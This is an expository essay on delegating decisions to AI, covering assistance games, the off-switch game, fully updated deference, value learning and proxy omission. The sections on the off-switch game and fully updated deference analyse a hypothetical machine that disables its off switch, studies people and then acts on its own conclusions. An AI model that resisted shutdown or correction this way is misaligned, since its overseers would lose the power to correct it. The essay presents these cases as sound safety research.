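One safeguard would be a "Last Judge", a broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky saw that a judge who is shocked by the distant future can't easily tell whether the machine has made a mistake or people have improved. Many Americans of 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and some of what horrified them would have been moral progress.

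Yudkowsky also favours the proposal because humanity would never turn its destiny over to an "external god". This is true only if the AI's predictions are accurate. The AI would act on its prediction of what people would choose after reflection, sometimes against what they actually choose, and people who haven't done that reflection are badly placed to check the prediction. Yudkowsky advises against trusting a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He would hold an AI to different rules because it might predict Fred's volition much more reliably than a politician could, but somebody would have to establish that first.

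### Learning by watching and asking

Nobody knew how to compute anyone's extrapolated volition. Value learning, a more modest research programme, started from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives a reward and learns behaviour that earns more of it. Inverse reinforcement learning infers from behaviour the reward that would explain it. Stuart Russell came to the idea in the late 1990s, when he wanted to train a simulated insect and realised that he didn't know what real cockroaches were optimising.

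The method starts with probabilities over possible rewards and revises them as evidence comes in. *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* (Russell, 2019) describes how Pieter Abbeel used it to teach a model helicopter aerobatics. Copying expert pilots' control movements had worked badly, because flying conditions never repeat exactly. The algorithm inferred the path the pilot was aiming for and flew it better than the pilot could.

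Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that watching people is not enough for a robot to learn what they value. A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't adopt the goal of having coffee itself. And if she makes coffee as efficiently as possible, she teaches the robot less than she would by slowing down, showing it where the spare coffee is, and letting it ask what the steam button does.

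"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) describes a human and a robot as players in a game where both receive the same payoff, which researchers now call an assistance game. In each round the payoff is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the actions of the human and the robot, and θ describes what the human wants. The human knows θ, but the robot has only probabilities over its possible values. Both players gain when the robot learns θ, so the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to ask, and nobody needs to program either behaviour separately.

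In their example, a woman makes two items of office stationery, and then her robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip and a staple are together worth $1 to her, but only she knows how the dollar divides. Suppose a paperclip is worth 49 cents and a staple 51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth $1.02. The robot would infer that she much prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth $45.90. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 2 cents, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth $50. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and the robot interprets her choice accordingly. A robot that assumed she was maximising only the value of the items she made herself would misinterpret her choice.

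Russell condenses the approach into three principles, which he intends as a guide for designers:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, it is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

Russell uses "preferences" to mean everything that a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. The machine is meant to learn these preferences from what people do, without copying their behavior. If an official takes bribes to pay for his children's schooling, it should learn that he badly wants his children to do well, and look for a way to help that harms nobody. Russell's simplest case has one person and one machine, so it leaves out the problem of whose values the machine should learn when people disagree. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang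 and colleagues, 2020) points out that the impossibility theorems of voting theory apply to this problem.

### The off-switch game

Yudkowsky argued in 2001 that an AI unsure of its goals could accept correction. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when such a machine would let someone switch it off. In their game, a machine whose goal is to serve a person can act at once without consulting her, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and let her decide whether to press the switch.

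Suppose the planned action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If the machine acts at once, the average result is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the result is 0. If it defers to her and she judges perfectly, she allows the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The machine therefore does best by leaving her able to switch it off, even without a built-in rule to obey her.

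Now suppose she makes the wrong choice at a rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring then yields 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e, which simplifies to 6 − 10e. If she errs 20% of the time, this is 4, still better than acting at once. If she errs 40% of the time, it falls to 2, and deferring no longer has an advantage. When the stakes are equal on both sides, the machine should defer only if the person is less likely than the machine to be wrong about the action.

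| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 0 | 9 | 7 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 0 | 9.9 | 7.9 |

Sometimes we would want the machine not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also used a more optimistic model of human error, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In one setting of that model, a person errs 45% of the time when the action would gain or lose 1 point, 12% of the time for 10 points, and about 0.03% of the time for 40. This seems too optimistic for decisions such as how to run an economy, where the stakes are high but the consequences are very hard to foresee.

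Designers can't solve the problem by keeping the machine permanently uncertain. In simulations, the machine was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence warranted. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick out actions worth proposing, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

### When the machine has learned enough

The bottom row of the table illustrates an objection known as the problem of fully updated deference. At 99% confidence, the machine gets 9.8 by acting and about 7.9 by deferring to someone who errs 20% of the time, so it acts. Acting would still be better than deferring even if the person erred only 2% of the time. In every assistance game, the machine learns about the person, and its reason to defer weakens as it does.

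Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, which presents the case made by Yudkowsky's institute, argues that the trouble can start much earlier. The machine might disable the switch, study people until it has learned all it can, and then act on its own conclusions. Suppose the machine in the top row, at 60% confidence, could disable the switch and learn enough to judge the action with 99% accuracy. That plan yields 6 − 10 × 0.01 = 5.9, compared with 4 for deferring now to someone who errs 20% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged that their result assumes the person's decision about the switch is the machine's only source of information.

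This calculation leaves out how people would feel about losing the switch. If keeping control is worth more than 1.9 points to them, deferring is again the better choice, and a machine that had learned their values would take that into account. But this assumes that the machine has already got an important value right, and people wanted a working switch in case it hadn't.

Russell says the machine will eventually stop deferring to the person it serves. This is fine if it started with some probability, however small, on her true preferences. As it becomes more certain it also becomes more accurate, and in the end she never has a reason to switch it off. It is a problem if the machine ruled out her true preferences from the start. If she values a paperclip at 12 cents but the machine considers only values between 25 and 75 cents, it will become certain that the answer is 25. If the colour of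 the sky isn't on its list of things people care about, it may turn the sky orange to get slightly better rainfall. Russell's remedy is never to rule out anything people might care about, and to let the machine add new items when someone's choices make no sense on the old list. He knew of no working system that did this.

Researchers have since made the list of possible goals much longer. Earlier studies used about ten reward parameters or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant for an environment with roughly 10^400 possible goals. Identifying one of them takes about 1,330 yes-or-no answers, compared with 8,000 for Yudkowsky's imaginary thousand-byte description of a good life. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives exact solutions for games in which the machine can resolve its uncertainty in a single step. The theory has become more practical, but the goal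 in *AssistanceZero* still comes from a distribution fixed in advance, so a longer list doesn't by itself meet Russell's condition.

Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the worry with a joke. People celebrate having built an AI that serves their preferences, and it announces that it will fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it isn't quite sure about. The AI is uncertain about the wrong thing, so asking people questions won't fix the problem.

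Both sides expect a machine to stop deferring to people once it has learned enough, and both think this is harmless if it has learned the right values. They disagree about whether anyone can write starting assumptions that lead it to those values. Arbital reports that as of 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed, while Russell treats the problem as difficult but ordinary research. The objection seems right about handover, because uncertainty protects people only until the machine resolves it. It matters much less for a booking agent, which will be unsure what its user wants for as long as anyone uses it and so should ask.

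### Bad at chess, or trying to lose?

Even if the list contains a person's true values, the machine still has to recognise them from her behaviour. A chess player who loses game after game may be bad at chess, or she may be a good player who wants to lose. Russell mentions that Lee Sedol, a former world Go champion, made at least one move against the program AlphaGo that guaranteed his defeat. His moves alone don't prove that he was trying to win, though everyone assumes he was.

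Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stated this puzzle as a theorem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her skills and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). Any reward function can produce any behaviour if it is paired with the right planner. For example, suppose we reverse all of the chess player's rewards and pair them with a planner that always acts against its rewards. The two reversals cancel, and she makes the same moves.

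More observation doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the machine can predict her behaviour perfectly in every situation. Asking her doesn't help either. If she says that she wants to win, the evidence still fits the absurd reversed explanation that she wants to lose and is as bad at saying so as she is at losing on purpose.

Scientists usually choose between such rivals by preferring the simplest explanation that fits, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. Measured by the length of the shortest program, reversing both the rewards and the planner adds almost nothing, so the two explanations are about equally simple. Some useless explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as that she has no preferences and just behaves this way, or that her only wish is to do exactly what she does. A realistic account is probably longer, because it has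 to record her biases in detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann support the conjecture that a realistic account is longer with argument, but they don't prove it.

Looking inside a person's head might help, but only with further assumptions. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob and decides to stay in the hand. Either she wants his money and has judged the odds from the cards, or she wants to flatter him by losing and has judged from his confident manner that he will win. Anyone who could read her thoughts as a labelled computer program would know which it was. Brains have no labels, so an observer would first have to decide which brain activity counts as her estimate of Bob's hand.

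### Ordinary assumptions

People routinely infer what others want from how they act, without concluding that a chess player who is trying to win wants to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about one another beyond a preference for simple explanations. They call these normative assumptions, and a couple of them would settle the chess case. One is that people do better on easy problems than on hard ones, so a player who captures an undefended queen but misses a five-move combination is probably trying to win. Another is that what people say about their own wishes is usually roughly true. The theorem rules out value learning without any such assumptions, which few would attempt. It doesn't show that the necessary assumptions are numerous or hard to find.

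Assumptions like these easily rule out the possibility that a person wants the opposite of everything she pursues, but they are less help in deciding which of her habits are mistakes. For example, a man says he wants to save money but spends it in the pub every Friday. He may be weak-willed, or he may value the company more than he admits. Many of the early methods assumed that people's errors are random. Random errors wouldn't take him to the pub every week, so under that assumption he must value going. A method that allows for weakness of will might lead to the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. Human judges don't always agree either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

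Distinguishing values from mistakes also creates a danger, because a machine that knows what someone wants, and that she pursues it badly, can often get her more of it by overruling her. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, the machine would gain by making her perfectly rational in pursuing her own goals. They note that the model cannot yet represent self-determination or the integrity of a person's mind. The chess player presumably wants to win by her own moves, so a machine that took over her games would have missed one of her values.

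Value learning thus spared researchers from writing values down but required them to choose assumptions for inferring those values. That is probably progress, because assumptions about how people err are likely to be fewer than the things people care about, and researchers can test them against the judgements people make of one another. In 2019 researchers still had to write most of these assumptions by hand; language models later began to absorb them from human writing. But a bad assumption can be harder to notice than a missing value, because it affects how the machine interprets complaints. If the hospital's admissions system assumes that managers overreact to bad publicity, it will treat their protests about the patients it turned away as a bias to correct for. The managers can still cancel the contract, unless they have delegated that decision too.

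## 2019–2026: Values that conflict, change or are made by choosing

One version of the argument against delegation holds even if value learning works perfectly and a machine knows everything about what people want and why. There may be no finished set of values to learn, because people's values contradict one another, keep changing, or leave some questions open until somebody chooses.

### Four reasonable conditions that cannot all hold

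In 2019 the computer scientist Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, took evidence of contradiction from population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Philosophers in this field have proved that several sets of plausible principles are inconsistent. Eckersley describes a theorem by Gustaf Arrhenius with four conditions, which in plain words are:

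- There is some group of very happy, equally well-off people whose existence is at least as good as that of any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- Making everyone better off while adding extra people whose lives are worth living doesn't make the world worse.
- If a small group is well off and a large enough group is badly off, it is at least as good for everyone to share a level somewhere in between, even one only slightly above the bottom.
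- If two populations are the same size and each is perfectly equal, the one where everybody is better off is better.

An example that gives each life a score shows the conflict. Any life above zero is worth living, though a life at 3 is barely so. The very happy group has 1,000 people, each with a score of 100.

| World | Who lives in it | Compared with the world above |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | – |
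| B | The same 1,000 at 101, and a million others at 1 | Not worse, since the original people gain and the newcomers' lives are worth living |
| C | All 1,001,000 people at 2 | At least as good, since people are equal and average welfare rises from 1.1 to 2 |
| D | All 1,001,000 people at 3 | Better, since everyone gains |

World D must therefore be better than world A. But everyone in D has a life barely worth living, so by the first condition A is at least as good as D. No ranking of the four worlds satisfies all the conditions.

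A machine that maximises something needs a complete ranking of outcomes, so it has to break one of the conditions. Learning from people won't help if they accept all four, because their comparisons between pairs of worlds will form the same cycle. Some philosophers drop a condition and accept, for example, that a vast population of lives barely worth living could be the best outcome. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any such choice into a system while people disagree about which condition to give up.

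He would instead give powerful systems uncertain objectives. The machine could leave some pairs of worlds unranked, but it would have to leave at least two comparisons in the circle open, because the others would settle a single open one. Or it could assign probabilities to the possible rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition must add up to at least 100%, and at least one must be 25% or higher. In the off-switch game, a machine could learn enough to remove its uncertainty, but more data about people will not lower this limit. The machine could still become certain by rejecting one condition outright.

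Eckersley's proposal rules out giving a system a complete ranking to maximise in high-stakes work. He applies the same criticism to rigid, rule-bound bureaucracies. People may still delegate to a system that cannot always decide between options, provided it has a sensible fallback, such as waiting, asking for supervision, looking for a clearly better option, or choosing at random. One of his rules, which a hospital could use for admissions, is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads the runner-up by a set margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.

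Few delegated decisions determine who will exist, though an AI governing a society would make many such decisions. Eckersley replies that a system allocating doctors' time already trades off length of life, quality of life and fertility, and that researchers have proved similar results about fairness. He also offers two conjectures without proof. The first is that powerful agents whose goals are open-ended and certain will almost always try to disempower others, and the second is that agents with uncertain goals will leave others alone unless those others pose a broad threat. In an example from Arbital, a machine disables its off switch so that it can study people undisturbed, which suggests how the second conjecture could fail.

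### Fair terms for people who disagree

Values conflict between people as well as within one person. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that designers' task is to find principles for AI that people can accept as fair even while they disagree about morality, and that this doesn't require discovering which moral theory is true. For instance, a devout Catholic and a utilitarian may never agree about assisted dying, but both might accept that a hospital's AI should explain the legal options truthfully and not pressure the patient.

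In *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022), the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas says Gabriel was applying an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls. Rawls held that where reasonable people disagree about moral truth, nobody should justify political arrangements by appealing to beliefs about it. Tasioulas doubts that this avoids the hard questions, because saying we should respect disagreement is itself a moral claim that needs defending. That seems right, but Gabriel's approach still makes the task smaller. The rules people can live under together are probably fewer than the things they value, just as a country's laws are shorter than a full account of what its citizens care about.

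Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the idea, central to Russell's principles, that AI should satisfy human preferences. A preference only ranks one option above another. People construct their preferences from reasons and from values such as honesty or beauty, and a machine given only the ranking will have trouble extending it to new cases in ways they would endorse. Sometimes people have no ranking. Someone might have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she is likely to be poor, and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them. A machine designed to rank everything would supply a ranking anyway, and might then steer her towards the option it ranked higher.

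Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that each system should follow standards suited to its social role, negotiated by everyone with a stake in it. Learning a reward from people's choices would remain acceptable for narrow tasks, where people are willing to trade their values off against one another. A general assistant that tries to maximize its total reward across tasks is more dangerous, because it gains by persuading its user to set easier ones. They would give the assistant firm preferences about how to do each task but none about which tasks it gets. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

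Their view favours delegating to many systems with limited roles over entrusting one powerful system with humanity's combined preferences. But Wang (2025) objects in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that the standards for a single role can conflict too. A doctor, for example, should prolong life and respect the patient's wishes, and a designer who specifies both duties still has to decide what the system should do when they clash.

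### Values that are unstated or still changing

Many of the relevant values may never be negotiated, because people don't know they hold them. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that people are unaware of most of their values. Someone buying an ordinary product considers its price, safety, looks, reliability, bulk and much else. Even if she could list 24 criteria, she couldn't say exactly how the product scores on each, or whether safety matters one and a half times or three times as much as sustainability. Heylighen adds that evolution never combined people's many likes and dislikes into a single score.

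Heylighen uses this to criticise explicit programming, not delegation. He thinks AI may well come to make better decisions than people if designers stop trying to write the values in. In his view, language models pick up unstated values from the text that people have written. He is right to infer that unstated values call for less programming. Hospitals hire nurses without writing out everything they want a nurse to care about, because nurses have already absorbed most of it. If a machine can absorb it too, hospitals shouldn't rule the machine out just because nobody can state those values.

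Unstated values do make the machine harder to check, because managers can't test it against values they don't know they have. With a new nurse, they can at least rely on a shared biology and a similar upbringing. Heylighen himself says that AI has acquired preferences without the bodily drives that anchor human values. His premise therefore supports delegating less where a violation would be hard to notice or impossible to undo.

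Values also change. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that culture and experience shape what people value, and that people's behaviour in turn reshapes their values. A system designed before most people worried about the environment would give it too little weight today. This is an argument against giving lasting control to a system with fixed goals, even if those goals were perfect at the start.

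Tzeng and Dignum recommend letting the system adapt as values change. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, also defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines. An adaptive system would have to distinguish a change of values from a lapse. If an employee who cares about honesty follows her manager's instruction to withhold something from a client during negotiations, the system shouldn't conclude that honesty has stopped mattering to her.

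Adaptation deals with outdated values, but McKinlay and colleagues note that AI systems may shape human values as well as serve them. An AI that ran the schools and the news could end up adapting to changes it had caused. Governments shape their citizens' values too, but rival parties, churches and newspapers push in other directions, and voters can remove a government whose teaching they dislike. The danger from an adaptive AI therefore depends on whether it leaves other sources of influence in place.

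### Hard choices

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues in a workshop draft, *Aligning AI with Human Values*, that people create some of their values by choosing. On her view, even a machine that tracked every change in people's values could not detect these values before the choice, because they would not yet exist.

An 80-year-old woman with heart disease might have to choose between two treatments. An operation would give her about five more years, but in a nursing home. Medication would give her about three years in her own house, where she could cook, garden and decide who visits. Even after she has talked to the doctors and seen the nursing home, neither option might seem better to her. They wouldn't be equally good either. If they were, any small improvement to one would make it better, but she would be just as torn if the surgeon told her to expect an extra month from the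 operation.

Chang argues that a choice can be this hard even when the person knows all the relevant facts. Someone tasting jasmine tea and rooibos knows best which she likes more right now, but she can still find that neither tastes better, that they don't taste equally good, and that a slight improvement in one wouldn't settle it. Chang also rejects the explanation that "better" is just a vague word. People can settle a merely vague question, such as whether some odd vehicle counts as a bus, by stipulating an answer or tossing a coin, but Chang thinks nobody should choose a child's foster home that way. Wang agrees that hard choices are not just cases of ignorance, but notes that a minority of philosophers think they are. If the minority is right, a better-informed machine could find out which treatment is better, and Chang's argument is much weaker.

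Chang says that the two treatments are "on a par". Each is better in some respects, they are good in very different ways, and overall they are in the same neighbourhood of value. If the woman commits herself to living independently, she gives the medication new value, which makes it the better treatment for her. She has to make this commitment herself, because the reasons on each side don't settle the choice. She also gains new reasons, for instance to turn down her son's offer of a room. Over a lifetime, such commitments help to make someone the person she is. She could also drift, which means taking the medication for its good points without committing herself to it. This is rational too, but the treatments remain on a par and she gains no new reason to turn down her son's offer.

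An AI system would normally handle her case by assigning weights to the goods. Let *w* be the number of years in a nursing home that are worth one year at home. The operation scores 5 and the medication scores 3*w*, so the medication scores higher whenever *w* is more than about 1.67. If the designers set *w* at 1.6, the system recommends the operation, and if they set it at 1.8, it recommends the medication. Any value they choose makes one option score higher or the two tie exactly. In a chapter that Wang quotes, Chang complains that "current technological design makes no room for hard choices".

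She proposes another possible output, which lets the system report that a choice is hard and return it to people with an explanation of how the options differ. If the woman commits to independence, the system raises the weight on independence just enough to favour the medication and uses the new weight in her later decisions. If the woman drifts, the system records her choice and leaves the weight unchanged.

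Chang says the system could not spare her the choice by predicting what she would commit to, even if the prediction were certain to be right. Only an actual commitment makes the medication better, and she hasn't made one. The error would also affect later decisions, because a system that had raised the weight on independence would treat some of her later hard choices as easy and settle them without asking her. If Chang is right, even a machine with every fact about this woman, including what she would choose, could not choose for her without taking something away.

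It takes away the woman's chance to make one of the treatments better by committing to that treatment. The treatment she gets is no worse, since neither was better. Chang thinks that drifting is rational, so she can't hold that people must commit themselves in every hard choice, only that they should have the opportunity. That opportunity matters much more in some choices than in others. Wang's example of a trivial hard choice is whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, where it would be fine to let a machine pick at random.

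Wang also doubts that systems should hand hard choices back to people in every field. A self-driving car may face many hard choices in one journey, and handing each one to the driver would defeat the car's purpose and could cause a crash. Chang accepts that her design would be too slow for some uses and concludes that AI is less suitable for fields full of hard choices. Her conclusion is reasonable for foster care but less convincing for driving, where the alternative is a human who has no time to reflect either.

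Current optimising systems also can't recognise hard choices. Flagging every case in which neither option is better on all counts would flag too many. Wang points out that this test would make it hard to choose between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, because the cake is better in one respect. He suggests giving a system several reasonable sets of weights and treating a choice as hard when those weights rank the options differently. If *w* could reasonably be anything from 1.5 to 2, the medication scores between 4.5 and 6, and the operation's 5 falls inside that range. An extra month raises the operation's score to about 5.08, so the choice stays hard. If the operation gave seven years in the nursing home, it would win under every weighting. Wang offers this as a concept and hasn't tested it.

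### Could an AI do what institutions do?

Defenders of delegation can reply that human institutions already make decisions despite such conflicts. A legislature can divide money between cancer care and schools even though its members don't share a moral theory or agree on how much of one is worth giving up for the other. It follows a procedure and reconsiders the budget the next year. An AI could likewise consult the people affected, apply a voting rule they had accepted, publish its reasons and revise its guidance as their values changed. This is a good answer to the problem of disagreement. It also largely answers Eckersley, since a system that follows a procedure, like a legislature, doesn't need a complete ranking of outcomes.

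Tasioulas would object that the worth of a procedure can depend on who carries it out. Patients mostly want a cancer diagnosis to be accurate and don't much mind whether it comes from a doctor or a machine, but criminal sentencing seems different to him. A robot judge might be less biased and more consistent than a human one, but it does not share in human solidarity, and people can't hold it to account as they can a human judge. Its sentences would therefore lack the reciprocity between citizens that he considers central to the rule of law. He thinks this would matter even if every case had a single correct sentence.

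But he admits that consistency matters too, and that there may be no uniquely best balance between the two. A defendant who has drawn a notoriously harsh judge might gladly give up some reciprocity for a fairer sentence. The objection is strongest where a decision expresses a community's judgement of someone, as a criminal sentence does, and much weaker for the allocation of parking permits. (Objections from consent and self-rule, which critics of handover pressed in late 2026, apply a similar thought to government as a whole.)

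The comparison with institutions only partly answers Chang. People already live with many hard choices that others made for them. The woman with heart disease had no say in the budget that determined which treatments her hospital offers. Chang herself accepts that a hiring committee can commit a firm to valuing productivity over creativity, and *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends her idea from individuals to groups of stakeholders. If a minister can commit a whole country, then most citizens never make the kind of commitment Chang wants to protect, and they would lose less if an AI made the minister's choice than a patient would if an AI chose her treatment. But when a minister chooses, somebody still makes the commitment, and citizens can argue with her beforehand and vote her out afterwards.

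Chang's objection doesn't apply if the AI organises the debate, counts the votes and carries out what people decide, because the commitments are then theirs. It applies in full if the AI simulates the debate and enacts the result it predicts, however accurate the simulation is. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would act on such predictions, although the people it modelled might ask to make their own hard choices. Revising the AI's guidance over time satisfies Chang only if the revisions record commitments that people have actually made.

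On Chang's view, people can therefore delegate a great deal of work, but they can't settle their values once and leave a machine to apply them forever, because new hard choices will keep arising. Whoever decides which choices count as hard also has considerable power. If the designers had allowed *w* to range only from 1.7 to 2, every weighting would have favoured the medication. The system would have classed the woman's case as easy and prescribed the medication, and she might never have learned that there was anything to decide.

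## 2020–2025: What a small error in the values would cost

The argument against delegation depends on human values being fragile as well as complex. Until 2020, the main support for fragility came from imagined cases, such as the future that preserves every human value except boredom. Researchers have since identified some conditions under which omitting a small part of those values ruins the outcome, and others under which it does little damage.

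### When leaving something out is ruinous

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved the theorem that Neth uses in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020). In their model, a robot works for a person who always prefers more of each attribute of the world. The robot is given a proxy for the person's preferences and changes the world bit by bit, within limited resources, until the proxy is as high as it can go. The theorem shows that every attribute the proxy omits ends up at the lowest level it can reach.

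Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem goes further and is about when the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Pick any level of utility *u* (a number for how good the world is by her standards), however low. The robot will eventually push her below it, whichever attributes the proxy mentions, if two things are true:

- For every *u*, the possible worlds with utility of at least *u* form a compact set. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than *u*.
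- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

Compactness is also necessary. Without it, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell can construct an incomplete proxy that the robot raises as high as possible while the person's utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

Diminishing returns are one way to get compactness. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility of a little more of it, divided by the resources that the extra amount uses up. If sensitivity falls towards zero as people get more of the attribute, and a few technical assumptions hold, the theorem applies. The robot keeps taking from things that people miss more and more to add to things they already have plenty of.

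One example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and limited resources cap the sum of their squares at 100. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and engagement. In a simulation, total value rose at first, levelled off, and then fell below where it had started. The same happened when the proxy used any other pair of attributes.

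The best mix in this example has 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If the omitted attributes could fall no lower than zero, the system would end with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, for a total of about 14.1. That loss of less than a third is bad but not catastrophic. The unlimited losses in the theorem require an attribute that can keep getting worse. Diversity of content probably can't, since a feed that shows everybody the same video has no diversity left to lose, but the well-being of a community can fall very far, as it does in a civil war.

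### Three goods and twelve units

Suppose an AI has twelve units of resources to divide among health, knowledge and friendship, and its proxy leaves out friendship. It starts from an even split and gradually moves friendship's four units to health and knowledge. How much value is lost depends on how the three goods combine.

| Health, knowledge, friendship | Plain sum | Sum of square roots | Sum of logarithms | Product |
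|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 6 | 4.16 | 64 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 12 | 5.89 | 3.91 | 50 |
| 5.9, 5.9, 0.2 | 12 | 5.31 | 1.94 | 6.96 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 12 | 4.90 | Below any number | 0 |

If value is a plain sum, people lose nothing, because a unit of knowledge fully makes up for a lost unit of friendship. With a sum of square roots, value falls from 6 to about 4.9, a loss of 18%. With a sum of logarithms, it falls without limit as friendship approaches zero, and with a product, it falls from 64 to 0.

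The last two columns rank every possible split in the same order, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, but they imply different attitudes to risk. Suppose someone can choose between a guarantee of the third row and a coin toss between the first row and the last. If she values the product, she takes the coin toss, which is worth 32 on average, while the guarantee is worth only about 7. If she values the sum of logarithms, she refuses any gamble that carries a chance, however small, of losing friendship altogether. Two people can therefore rank every world the same way and still disagree about how much an omission matters.

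Complexity doesn't determine which column is right. Suppose people valued a hundred goods and had 400 units to divide among them. With square roots, an even split is worth 200, and leaving out one good reduces this to about 199. Each addition to the list makes a single omission less serious. With a product, leaving out one good out of a hundred still reduces the value to zero. A long list of values is therefore compatible with hardly any fragility and with extreme fragility. (Even with square roots, a proxy that mentioned only one of the hundred goods would lose 90% of the value, so an omission has to be small for this to be reassuring.)

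Some human values seem to matter more to the rest than others do. Consciousness seems to multiply most other values, since knowledge and comfort do nobody any good if nobody experiences anything. But if chess disappeared, its players would be sad for a while and then presumably take up something else.

### Restraint and correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two changes to the model would make the robot useful, even with an incomplete proxy.

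One remedy is to stop the robot from affecting anything the proxy omits. Suppose people have 3 units of health, 3 of knowledge and 4 of friendship, with two units left over, and the proxy omits friendship. A robot that must leave friendship at 4 can still raise health and knowledge to 4 each, and every gain in its proxy is a real gain. But the robot has to leave alone many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have tried to do this by penalising changes to the world in general, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain hard to do reliably.

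The other is to let people inspect the world at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the robot off. This doesn't help in the worst case, where the robot destroys a huge amount of friendship for a trivial gain in health before the first inspection. Switching it off immediately is then the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, taking from the goods the proxy omits only as much as it can use to increase the others. People can then tell it to work on whatever they currently care about most. If they have 2 units of health, 4 of knowledge and 6 of friendship, and value each good at the square root of its amount, they would start with health, where an extra unit adds the most value, and give new instructions as the amounts change.

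This guarantees improvement until no good is more urgent than the rest, but only if the robot works slowly compared with how fast people react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its instructions. People must also be able to see what has happened and know what they now care about. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible world in the model, but requires the assumptions behind each. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with work on a simpler idea, limiting how hard an AI optimises. Such a limit would have helped with the recommendation system, which did some good before it did harm.

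These results are encouraging for limited delegation because they mean that people can do well with an incomplete list of their values as long as they can keep correcting it. A hospital that reviews its admissions system every month does roughly this. A society that permanently handed general control to an AI could no longer make such corrections, so it would depend entirely on the AI's restraint.

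### How small is the target?

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, extended the question to the whole long-term future. It compares possible futures with a "best feasible" future, defined as one better than 99.99% of the ways things might go, and gives extinction a value of zero. A future is "mostly great" if it is worth at least half as much as the best feasible one, which means it is at least as good as a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction.

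A free and prosperous society could still go badly wrong, although many people would expect it to pass this test easily. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live happily and do almost anything they like, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Such a society might treat conscious software as property, or give it the vote and lose control to a software population that grows much faster than the human one. People might also spend their resources on bliss without friendship or knowledge, which would be a disaster if those things matter in themselves, whereas if only experience matters, the disaster would be to spend resources on friendship and knowledge that could have produced more bliss.

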